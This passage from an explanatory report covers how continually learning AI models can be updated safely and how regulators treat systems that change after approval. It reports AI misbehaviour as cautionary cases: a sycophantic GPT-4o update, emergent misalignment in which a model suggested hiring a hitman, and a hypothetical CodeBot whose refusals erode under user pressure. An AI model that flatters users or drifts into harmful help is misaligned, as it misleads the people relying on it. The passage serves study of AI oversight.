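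In these experiments the floor was the original policy's estimated performance, so the guarantee didn't protect later improvements. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar rule to self-driving but compares each candidate with the current policy, so the standard normally rises with each success. However, its simple estimate of the current policy's performance could be too low by chance. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) accounts for this uncertainty by calculating a lower bound on the difference between the new policy and a baseline.

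The risk of error also accumulates over updates. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy, over any number of updates, was at most twice the chance for a single update. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to k times the single-update chance for k updates. At 5% per update, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and guarantees nothing. A product updated every five hours would reach 20 updates in about four days. Thomas notes that the true risk may be lower than this limit. A developer can require more confidence for each update, but that takes more data, as with the statistical approval rules for medical software.

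The proof also assumes that the environment doesn't change, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only approximate if it does. The guarantee covers only the recorded reward, so the sycophantic GPT-4o update might well have passed if OpenAI had applied this test with user approval as the reward.

### Certifying a region of updates

Approving updates one at a time is expensive. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead try to approve a whole region of parameters in advance, so that every update inside it is acceptable:

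1. Choose a property that a computer can check, such as at least 80% accuracy on a set of examples.
2. Draw a box around the current parameters by giving each one a lowest and a highest permitted value.
3. Calculate, layer by layer, the range of outputs that any model in the box could produce, and use it to find the worst possible accuracy.
4. Enlarge the box as far as possible while the worst case still meets the requirement.
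5. Train the model on new data with any method. After each step, move any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

Suppose a tiny model adds two weights, 2 and 1, and the total must be at least 2. If each weight may move by up to 0.5, the lowest possible total is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so every update within these limits is safe. If training proposes weights of 4 and 0, the method changes them to 2.5 and 0.5, even though the proposed weights were also safe, with a total of 4.

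Since the examples are a sample, the certificate needs a margin for error. With 1,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points. A worst-case accuracy of 90% on the sample therefore certifies a worst-case accuracy of about 86% on similar data.

One certificate covers any number of updates that stay inside the box, which makes this approach attractive for continual updating. To rule out a password-leak rate above 1 in 10,000, a developer would still need about 30,000 fresh test cases, and the calculation would have to show that no model in the box could fail any of them. But the developer would need those test cases once for the whole box, instead of once for every release. The guarantee holds only while users' requests resemble the test cases.

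The extra computation was manageable in small experiments. Training on two digit-recognition tasks took 43 seconds instead of the usual 16. The loss of flexibility could be more serious. In one test, a network that had to learn new digits while still recognising the old ones reached only 20% accuracy on the new digits when it had to stay inside the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues raised this to 73% on average by using examples of the next task to decide which weights to leave free, but a developer whose product learns from live users may not know what the next task will be.

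Large networks are a bigger problem because the calculation assumes that the worst cases in every layer could occur together, so the range of possible outputs tends to grow with each layer. To keep the certificate, the box may have to be so narrow in the early layers that their weights can barely change. In the experiments with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left the models unchanged and trained one small layer on top to recognise hate speech or judge the tone of a text. They certified non-trivial levels of accuracy on the original task, sometimes with a small loss on the new one. This is far from certifying an update to all of a chatbot's weights.

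Anisimov and colleagues use the same idea in reinforcement learning. They trained an agent to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then adapted it to a lake with the holes in different places. All the adapted agents learned to cross the new lake, but on the old one they did as follows:

| Method | Critical squares where the agent chose a safe move | Routes without a fall |
|---|---|---|
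| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% |
| EWC, which penalises changes to important weights | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt, which keeps the weights in a certified box | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows why a high average can mislead. Ordinary training left the agent safe on 88% of the critical squares, but its routes usually went through one where it was not safe.

SafeAdapt requires a label for every dangerous move on the lake, and it guarantees safety only on the old lake. The proof also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. Chatbots usually pick each word at random, weighted by its probability, so a dangerous answer could appear even if a safe one were more likely.

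### Updating a model without changing its file

The method in *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that an updated model can always return to the exact file its developer released. It uses the rounding in compressed models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a block of weights. Each code covers a range of values, which Liu and colleagues call a cell. Suppose neighbouring codes stand for 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. A weight can move from 0.30 to 0.34 without changing its stored code, because 0.34 still rounds to 0.30. Moving it to 0.36 would change the code.

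The method works as follows:

1. Freeze the released codes and scales.
2. Calculate how far each weight can move before it reaches the nearer edge of its cell, leaving a small safety margin.
3. Train an adjustment for each weight, using a formula that cannot exceed this distance.
4. Round the updated weights with the original scales and check that every code matches the released file.
5. Store the adjustments in a separate file. Deleting that file restores the released model.

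Liu and colleagues taught new facts to compressed versions of the open models Qwen3 and Gemma, which then recalled 83 to 99% of the facts. In the largest model they checked, which had about 24 billion adjustable weights, every code matched. The check failed in only two runs. In each, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update in a row.

The room for learning runs out if each update starts from the previous one. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, each update typically left 78 to 85% of the room available before it. If each update leaves 80%, about a third of the original room remains after five updates and a tenth after ten. The developer can make more room by rounding the model again, but that creates a new release, and rounding again changed between 1% and 35% of the codes, depending on the experiment.

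The model's behaviour can change while the released file stays the same, because users get the file plus the adjustments. In one sequence of six tasks, the score on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, fell by 8.2 points after the first task, before any change to the released file. In a more extreme case, Liu and colleagues took a training run that had gone badly wrong and moved every weight back inside its cell. The resulting model would still have rounded to exactly the released file, but its perplexity was 2.1 million, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing each next token from 2.1 million equally likely options. The released model's perplexity was between 11 and 29, depending on the text.

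Liu and colleagues state that tests of the released model don't validate the updated one. Their method gives developers a fixed reference and a reliable way to return to it, but developers still have to test each update for safety.

### Staged release and monitoring

Some faults will get through any check before release, so developers often give a new version to a small share of users first, which is called a canary release. At Tab's scale, sending 1% of traffic to a new version for two hours would cover about 333,000 requests. If the new version leaked a password once in 10,000 requests, about 33 requests would be affected, instead of 3,300 if all traffic had gone to it. But a leak that occurs once in a million requests would have only a 28% chance of appearing in that time.

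The developer also has to recognise a fault when it appears, which is harder if users like the faulty version, as they seemed to with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A short trial can miss harm that takes months to emerge, however large the trial is. Longer trials catch more, but they delay good updates and are hard to fit between releases when a product updates every few hours.

*AssuranceOps*, by DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, treats canary releases, monitoring and rollback as normal practice for safety-critical AI, but argues that they don't show whether a system remains suitable for its purpose. To show that, developers need an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, and they have to revise it when the system or its surroundings change. For instance, the claim that an autonomous ship can navigate safely in fog depends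 partly on tests of its vision model, so the developer needs to repeat those tests after retraining the model.

DNV suggests saving effort by checking only the parts of a system that a change affects. This is practical when the parts are separate components, such as a vision model and navigation software. It is much harder within a single large network, where training on one task can damage apparently unrelated abilities.

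### What rollback can't undo

If monitoring reveals a harmful update, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. A complete copy restores the parameters exactly, so with the same software and inputs the model behaves as it did before. The developer first has to find a checkpoint without the fault. If the fault appeared in the past three weeks and the product has a release every five hours, there are about 100 checkpoints to consider. As long as the fault persists once it appears, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range will find the last checkpoint without it in about seven tests. If the fault is rare, each test might need tens of thousands of trials.

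Rolling back an update can't make a leaked password secret again or restore a deleted file. It also doesn't remove insecure code that programmers have already accepted, or change the mind of someone who followed bad medical advice.

Restoring an earlier model doesn't remove the faulty version's influence from the data. Suppose a faulty version of a coding assistant promotes an insecure library, and thousands of programmers start using it. After the rollback, the library is still in their code. The restored model reads that code as context, and the developer may also train the next version on it. The logs contain every suggestion that programmers accepted from the faulty version, so training on them could bring the fault back. The developer therefore has to quarantine the data from the affected period, as well as any notes the system wrote to an external memory. It may be impossible to identify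 everything the faulty version influenced.

An old checkpoint may also no longer be safe. If an update fixed a vulnerability but introduced a worse fault, rolling back restores the vulnerability. The developer may then need to switch off a feature or block certain requests until a repaired version is ready.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is designed to intervene before harm occurs. It combines a complex controller, which may be a learning system, with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

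A self-driving car that travels at up to 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs up to 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks twice a second, the car may travel another 10 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore hand over to the simple braking controller once an obstacle is within 50 metres.

The car then stops in time however badly the learning controller behaves, and developers can update that controller without verifying it again. This guarantee holds only if the sensors detect the obstacle, the brakes work as assumed and the switch is reliable. On an icy road, 50 metres would not be enough. A larger margin helps, but it makes the simple controller take over more often when there is no danger.

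The right simple controller for a chatbot is less clear. Refusing to answer is simple, but it isn't always safe, as when someone asks how to help a person who has stopped breathing. The monitor would also have to detect a harmful conversation before the harm was done, and there is no formula for that like the one for braking distance.

### Requirements that are hard to write down

Each of these guarantees needs a precise statement of what to protect. For an agent on a frozen lake, a short program can label every move towards a hole as unsafe. The rule "Do not manipulate a vulnerable user" has no such definition, because the same sentence may be helpful to one person and harmful to another. Listing the unsafe cases is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token messages.

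If a developer had another AI model label harmful answers and certified that updates never produce an answer with that label, the certificate would be only as reliable as the labels. The updated model could still learn kinds of harm that the labels miss, as happened with Williams and colleagues' filter.

Developers can specify some broader properties exactly, such as a maximum KL divergence from the previous version. KL divergence helped predict forgetting in one set of experiments, but even a small limit allows a rare failure to become much more common. Developers may also fail to think of the property that matters. Before the experiments on emergent misalignment, few would have thought to check whether training on insecure code made a model suggest hiring a hitman.

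Exact rules work better for limiting what an agent can do than for judging whether it did what the user wanted. A developer can use separate software to stop a payment agent from spending more than $100 at a time, and no update to the model can change that limit. But the software can't tell whether the user wanted a $90 payment.

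## How regulators treat systems that change after approval

Even a developer who can test and reverse an update may still need a regulator's permission to release it. Approval usually covers one specific design, so the law has to define when a changed system counts as a new one. Reviewing every change separately would be far too slow for continual updating. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency took a median of 162 days to clear these devices in 2024. A product updated every five hours would go through almost 780 versions in that time.

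### Medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the exception applies only if the device remains safe and effective.

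The FDA explained what it expects from plans for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the current version of this guidance dates from August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but the statute behind it is. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient or accepting images from another make of scanner. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
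- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

The tests should compare each updated device with both the original and the last updated version, which helps prevent bio-creep, where small losses in performance add up over successive updates. If a change misses its pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, they should record this and leave the change out. Departing from an authorised plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

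One hypothetical FDA example is hospital software that monitors heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms if the share of emergencies detected stays within a fixed margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original detects 90% and the margin is two percentage points, so a retrained version must detect at least 88%. A retrained version gives significantly fewer false alarms and detects 89.5% of 5,000 test emergencies. Allowing for sampling error, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 88.8%, so the plan allows the update. If the version had the same score on only 500 emergencies, the manufacturer could be 95% confident only that the true rate was above 87.2%, and the update would fail.

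In a second scenario, retraining leaves both measures unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the new version can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer would need a new submission to add prediction to the device's approved uses, because the plan contains no method for testing it. A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer tests it differently. In the FDA's example, a manufacturer retrained its ventilator software as planned but had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

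The guidance also covers devices that install model updates automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency is willing to consider plans for these devices but warns that they are more complex. It suggests limiting what automatic updates may change and urges manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency beforehand. A plan should state how often updates will happen and whether every device will receive the same update or each hospital's copy will adapt separately.

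So the law doesn't forbid a medical device that keeps learning. But its future changes are hard to describe precisely enough to test, especially if it learns from whatever its users do. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were still "locked", meaning they couldn't adapt over time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) likewise found that most used fixed algorithms.

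Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung disease, is a locked device that its manufacturer updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The manufacturer tested the new version on patients whose data wasn't used in training, and checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups. This is a gated release, like those at Cursor, but such updates are much less frequent.

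Most AI devices are authorised without a predetermined change control plan, though the counts disagree. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues' *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) found plans for only 43 of 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Almarie and colleagues counted 28 among 168 devices in 2024, and the consultancy Innolitics, in its *2025 Year in Review*, counted 30 among 295 in 2025. Those two counts total 58 plans, more than the 43 Dabek and colleagues found across all three years.

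Inconsistent records may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with plans and found that the FDA's database did not match the device's summary for nine of them. It also found that use of these plans was growing, since the FDA had cleared 22 of the 34 devices in 2025.

None of the public summaries for those 34 devices described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain such details, but hospitals and outside researchers can't check them.

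In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. A device may also depend on another company's general-purpose model, which could change without the device maker doing anything. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says manufacturers may therefore have to monitor that model too.

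The discussion paper sets no policy. Its suggestion would suit adaptive systems, but it would make the FDA depend more on monitoring after release, which, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is weaker than the agency's review beforehand. In April 2025 the industry trade association AdvaMed also objected to the existing guidance on plans, calling it "inconsistent with the statutory authority", as McCarty (2025) reports in *Advamed AI policy document criticizes FDA's AI PCCP guidance*.

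### The European Union's AI Act

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that the United States leaves much of its AI regulation to sector-specific agencies. The EU's AI Act covers many sectors in one law. Its most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements.

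Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), this means a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act covers systems that keep learning after approval. It exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider planned them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. Suppose a hiring system updates its ranking of applicants every week based on recruiters' decisions. The provider could document this process and promise that error rates for men and women will stay within two percentage points of each other. A weekly update within that limit would probably be exempt. Using the system to decide whom to dismiss would change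 its purpose and require a new assessment.

A provider who wrote only that the system "will improve with use" would have determined very little in advance. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail is enough. The Act's concept of a substantial modification also doesn't match any single concept in the EU's separate law on medical devices.

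The exemption resembles the FDA's plans but often involves less outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews a plan before a manufacturer can use it. For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, including hiring, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so nobody else has to approve the planned changes.

Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or to reduce the risk as far as possible. They must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The hiring system could easily create such a loop. If recruiters interview only the 20 applicants it ranks highest, it never gets evidence that it was wrong to reject the others. The Act leaves the choice of remedy to the provider. One option is to send recruiters a few lower-ranked applicants at random, much as a bandit algorithm explores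 options that currently look worse.

These requirements don't yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, which could discourage providers from making large improvements to them.

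Coding assistants such as Tab and general chatbots would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so the rules on substantial modification and feedback loops would not have covered the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Aviation

Aviation had an early fatal accident with a controller that adapted during use. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had little effect in the thin air there and a strong effect lower down, so the controller had to keep changing its gain, which is how strongly it reacted to errors. The third X-15 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly and then lowered it.

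On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls of a plane flown by Michael Adams. The plane drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about 230,000 feet. It came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, but its adaptive controller then began to oscillate rapidly, which kept the controller from reducing its gain as the air thickened. The plane broke up and Adams died. Investigators attributed the initial loss of control to distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo, and the break-up to the controller.

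A high gain is dangerous because a correction can overshoot by more than the original error. In a simplified example, each correction removes 80% of the current error. If thicker air then triples the effect of the same control-surface movement, each correction becomes 240% of the error. An error of 1 becomes −1.4, then 1.96, and the oscillation keeps growing.

The same aircraft had returned safely from 64 earlier flights. If those flights had been independent trials under the same conditions, they would have shown only that the chance of losing the plane was below about 5% per flight. They provided even less evidence about how the controller would behave after a spin at five times the speed of sound.

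In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) re-examined the accident by simulating the aircraft with a more modern adaptive controller, which engineers can derive from a mathematical proof of stability and which allows for the physical limits of the control surfaces. The simulated aircraft remained stable in conditions where the MH-96 failed. Adaptation in flight therefore isn't necessarily unsafe, but the proof depends on a good model of the aircraft and covers a few adjustable settings. There is no comparable proof for a large neural network that keeps learning.

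Aviation regulators require approval for changes to a certified design, with a simpler procedure for minor ones. A neural network that altered its own weights in flight would change the design without approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) therefore distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. Developers can test each version of a learned system before it flies. A learning system would also need assurance while it operates, and the FAA has not established a general method for providing it.

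The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and leaves out those that learn in operation. A supplier can still collect flight data, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version. This is slower than letting the model learn during flights, but everyone knows which version is in use.

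### General-purpose models

Rules for general-purpose models often depend on how much computing power went into training. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so needs additional safety measures, if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning towards it.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this approach works less well when capabilities come from sources other than the original training. Learning after release could become one such source. Goemans and colleagues still want rules for models, since training may remain the main limit on what AI can do, but they think regulators need to add other rules.

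Computing power is an especially poor measure of a small update's effect. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with only 6,000 training examples. Yet under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters took 10²⁵ calculations to train, and each update trains it on 5 billion tokens. By a standard estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, each update uses 3 × 10²¹ calculations. Even if regulators added the updates together, a company releasing one every five hours would need about 1,100 updates, or nearly eight months, to reach a third.

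Rules tied to versions are hard to apply when it is unclear which updates count as a new version. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but it does not define "substantially modified". If every small update counted, a developer could have to publish several reports a day, but if none did, a model could change a great deal over a year without a new report.

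The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines an assistant, CodeBot, that keeps learning from its conversations. Some users who argue with a refusal are security professionals with a good reason for asking. CodeBot learns that giving in usually satisfies people, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. No single update would look like a new version. If CodeBot then helped somebody commit a crime, it would also be hard to tell whether the original training or the later learning was the cause.

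The EU partly avoids the problem by treating a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's duties continue through every update. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers should revise their risk reports when they have reason to think the old conclusions no longer hold, but they still need a way to notice when that happens.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model can drift from the version that evaluators tested before it is evaluated again. This would cost much less than a full evaluation after every update. How well it works depends on what the developer measures, because rare failures can rise sharply even when the total change is small. Basing the limit on refusals or leaked passwords would be more useful than basing it on total change, though developers could still miss harms that nobody had thought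 to measure.

Detailed logs of what a model learned after release would help investigators trace a fault to particular updates. Storing them would be fairly cheap. At two kilobytes per request, Tab's 400 million daily requests would need about 800 gigabytes a day. But people would have to analyse the logs, and useful ones might contain private code, medical questions or business secrets. Users may also have a legal right to get their data deleted. A developer could keep only summaries, or digital fingerprints that prove which data the developer used, but an auditor would then learn much less about why the model changed.

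Requiring fresh approval can also delay repairs. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but a review of several months would have left people using it. Regulators could let developers return to an approved version immediately and review urgent repairs afterwards. They would need to define "urgent" narrowly, or developers could use the exception for ordinary updates.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also argues that auditors would need continuing access to a learning model's training data, updates and current weights. Anthropic began a similar arrangement in late 2026, although the models involved don't learn from every conversation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners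 that regulators place inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators work under agreements with the companies they examine, and the agreements don't give regulators direct access.
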